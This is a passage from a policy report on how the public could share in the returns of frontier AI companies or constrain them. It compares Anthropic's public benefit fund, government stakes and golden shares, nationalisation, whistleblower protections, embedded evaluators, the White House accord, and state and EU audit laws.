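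The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic's board and management control its money until they give it away. The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose that board. None of the fund's possible beneficiaries has a vote or a right to be paid.

Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could give in different ways. The choice also let it avoid several rules. An American private foundation must generally distribute about 5% of its assets each year and publish its tax return, and a state attorney general can sue it for misusing charitable money. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political giving, but the owner of such a company can normally rewrite its rules. A day after the announcement, Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would govern the fund, who could receive money or when, according to Business Today's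 *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, which Anthropic hadn't disclosed either. The wording is ambiguous. If each step is 50% above the last, a company worth five times the baseline would have passed three steps, and the fund could have received 11%. If each step is half of the original baseline, the company would have passed eight steps, and the fund could have received 21%. In both cases, the board may decide to add nothing.

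Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and its matching of employees' donations will together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*). That is an unusually large commitment, but Anthropic, its founders and its staff will decide what counts as the public good.

If the fund gave away its shares instead of cash, the public would also get a small say. These Class N shares would gain votes once unaffiliated owners held them, so the recipients would have about 10% of Class A and therefore about 5% of the general votes.

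### Government stakes and veto shares

The US government has become a shareholder in dozens of companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since the start of Trump's second term. Of the two best-known deals, one gave the government shares but no say in how the company is run, and the other gave it a say but no shares.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for 9.9% of the company. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants it had awarded but not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a military chip programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The stake was later worth about $41 billion, but the government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

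The federal government holds one "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which carries no claim on profits. It received the share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. U.S. Steel's charter requires the president's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or close certain plants, and lets him appoint one director. That September the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected and the company dropped the plan, according to press reports.

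A golden share in an AI developer could require the government's consent before the company moved its model weights abroad or merged with a rival. It could also cover the release of models above a danger threshold, but someone in government would have to understand the test results well enough to judge them. No frontier developer has issued such a share. A court could enforce one, because acting without the required consent would violate the company's charter.

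Both kinds of stake give the government a conflict of interest, because it regulates AI companies and buys from them, and a strict rule could reduce the value of its own shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that the referee now has "a personal stake in the teams". He also said the government had bought the stakes without congressional approval. Trump said in November that he would have loved a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but didn't want to be sued. His administration sets export controls that affect how many chips Nvidia can sell.

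### Nationalisation and a public developer

Nationalisation would give the government the returns and full control. The president probably couldn't order it alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. At its price on 4 December, Anthropic would have cost $1.65 trillion, nearly a quarter of a year's federal spending. At that price, taxpayers would profit only if the company grew faster than investors already expected.

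A government could instead set up its own AI developer. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose data and training methods are open to everyone. It is much less capable than the best commercial models, and catching up would be very expensive, judging by Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments. Even a weaker public developer could be useful because it would employ people who can check companies' claims about their models and don't depend on those companies for work.

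### Would this only move the power to the state?

Government ownership would remove the independent suppliers who could refuse a leader's demands. Under Sanders's plan, for example, a president who could dismiss the seven commissioners, or who filled the commission with loyalists, could influence every major American developer at once. The developers would then no longer be independent checks on each other.

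Sanders would reply that a few billionaires have this power now, and that voters can remove a president but not Musk. That is a fair answer while elections work normally, but a weaker one if a leader uses AI to avoid losing power, as people who study coups worry could happen.

A narrow veto is much less dangerous than nationalisation, which would let officials give the company's AI orders as well as block its decisions. But officials can use even a narrow veto to demand favors. U.S. Steel's charter gives the veto rights to Trump by name while he is president. A safer version would give them to a body with several members and fixed terms, require it to publish its reasons, and let a court review its decisions.

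The public could receive a share of the returns without any control over the companies. A fund that held non-voting shares and paid every resident by a fixed formula would give officials little power to abuse, though they could still take the money. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed roughly half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. A dividend that needs political approval each year is therefore less secure than shares that people own outright.

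### Expiry dates and different directors

Some reforms would redistribute votes but not financial returns. Bebchuk and Kastiel, for example, propose that founders' extra votes should expire. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require newly listed companies to end such extra votes within seven years. Neither exchange adopted the rule, so the votes expire only if the company's charter requires it.

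Twilio, a software company, had such a clause, and its extra votes expired in June 2023, seven years after it listed. Activist investors pressed for changes, and the founder resigned as chief executive in January 2024. Expiry dates can shift power, but to investors who mostly want higher returns. They would also come late for AI. If Anthropic's special share had a seven-year limit, the founders would keep it until November 2033.

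Public directors, appointed by the public or the government, would represent people who don't own shares. No frontier developer has any. Under a 1962 law, the president appointed three of the fifteen directors of Comsat, the American satellite company, and for decades he appointed five of the eighteen at the mortgage company Fannie Mae. These directors were a minority with the same legal duties as the others, and they didn't prevent Fannie Mae's accounting scandal. Congress abolished Fannie Mae's presidential seats in 2008. Public directors would need a majority or a right to block certain decisions to have much effect.

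German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 domestic staff, but shareholders effectively choose the chair, who can break a tie. Employees of AI companies know more about the models than outside shareholders do. But many own shares in their employer, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees won't necessarily use their limited votes the way the public would like.

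### Protecting staff who speak up

Employees can also help the public by reporting problems that outsiders can't see, but companies have used shares to discourage them. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported on them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. If an employee's job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a large developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Employees enforce these protections by suing and can recover legal fees. Staff in other jobs aren't covered, although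 California's general law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct.

The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered violations of its AI Act since August 2026, and the office that enforces the Act runs a confidential reporting channel. In the US Senate, Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect whistleblowers at AI companies nationwide. Such protections make it safer to report a danger, but the company or a regulator still decides what to do about the model.

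### Evaluators inside the companies and the White House accord

In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). These evaluators could see a problem while a model was still in training, whereas a lawsuit or a shareholder vote would come far too late. METR has already reviewed internal data at Anthropic and has published an investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face.

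But an evaluator who can only report to management has little power. The company can end the arrangement, limit what evaluators see or refuse permission to publish. No statute requires either company to keep its promise, and no specific penalty applies if it doesn't. The promise would mean more if each company published a contract that guaranteed access, let evaluators warn a regulator directly and barred the company from dismissing them over an unwelcome finding.

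On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, sets no penalty and cannot be enforced in court. He later chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

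The accord may still have some legal effect. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would therefore risk legal action, while one that openly withdrew from the accord would face only criticism.

### Audit and transparency laws

Several governments have made parts of these promises compulsory. The table gives the main duties for the largest developers.

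| Law | What the company must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
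| EU, AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Illinois has also passed legislation for outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

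The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, enough to matter even to Anthropic. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, showing that he will take a developer to court, but nobody knows yet how judges will interpret these new duties.

California and New York can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, but their laws don't let officials halt a release. Under California's SB 53, a developer can materially weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The federal government may also try to overturn the state laws, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules that conflict with his policy.

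The EU can go further. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it if it doesn't comply. This gives a public body a legal way to stop a release in the EU without owning any of the company, though the company could keep selling the model elsewhere. The Commission has had this power for only a few months, so there is little experience to judge it by.

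| Arrangement | Who receives the returns | Who can stop a decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and index funds | Savers, in proportion to their holdings | Fund managers can vote, but founders outvote them at four of the leading companies | Exists |
| Windfall clause | People or causes that the contract names | Nobody outside the company | Proposed |
| OpenAI's 5% for the government | The US government or citizens, depending on the terms | Depends on the terms | Discussed |
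| Sanders's wealth fund | Every American | A federal commission, if the law overrides founders' votes | Proposed |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Whomever Anthropic chooses | Nobody outside Anthropic | Exists |
| Ordinary government stake | Taxpayers | The government, if it keeps its votes; at Intel it mostly gave them up | Exists at Intel, but not at a frontier developer |
| Golden share | Existing shareholders | The president, on listed matters | Exists at U.S. Steel, but not at a frontier developer |
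| Nationalisation | Taxpayers | The government | Proposed |
| Public developer | Users of its models | The public bodies that run it | Exists in Switzerland, below the frontier |
| Expiry of founders' extra votes | Existing shareholders | Ordinary shareholders, after the expiry date | Exists at some companies, but not at a frontier developer |
| Public or employee directors | Existing shareholders | Those directors, if they have a majority or a veto | Employee seats exist in Germany; proposed for AI |
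| Whistleblower protection | No change | Nobody directly; staff can alert officials | Exists in California and the EU; proposed federally |
| Embedded evaluators | No change | Nobody directly; evaluators can report | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | No change | Nobody outside the companies | Exists, but not enforceable |
| State transparency and audit laws | No change | Nobody directly; officials can fine companies | In force in California; New York's starts in January 2027; Illinois has legislated |
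| EU AI Act | No change | The European Commission, within the EU | In force |
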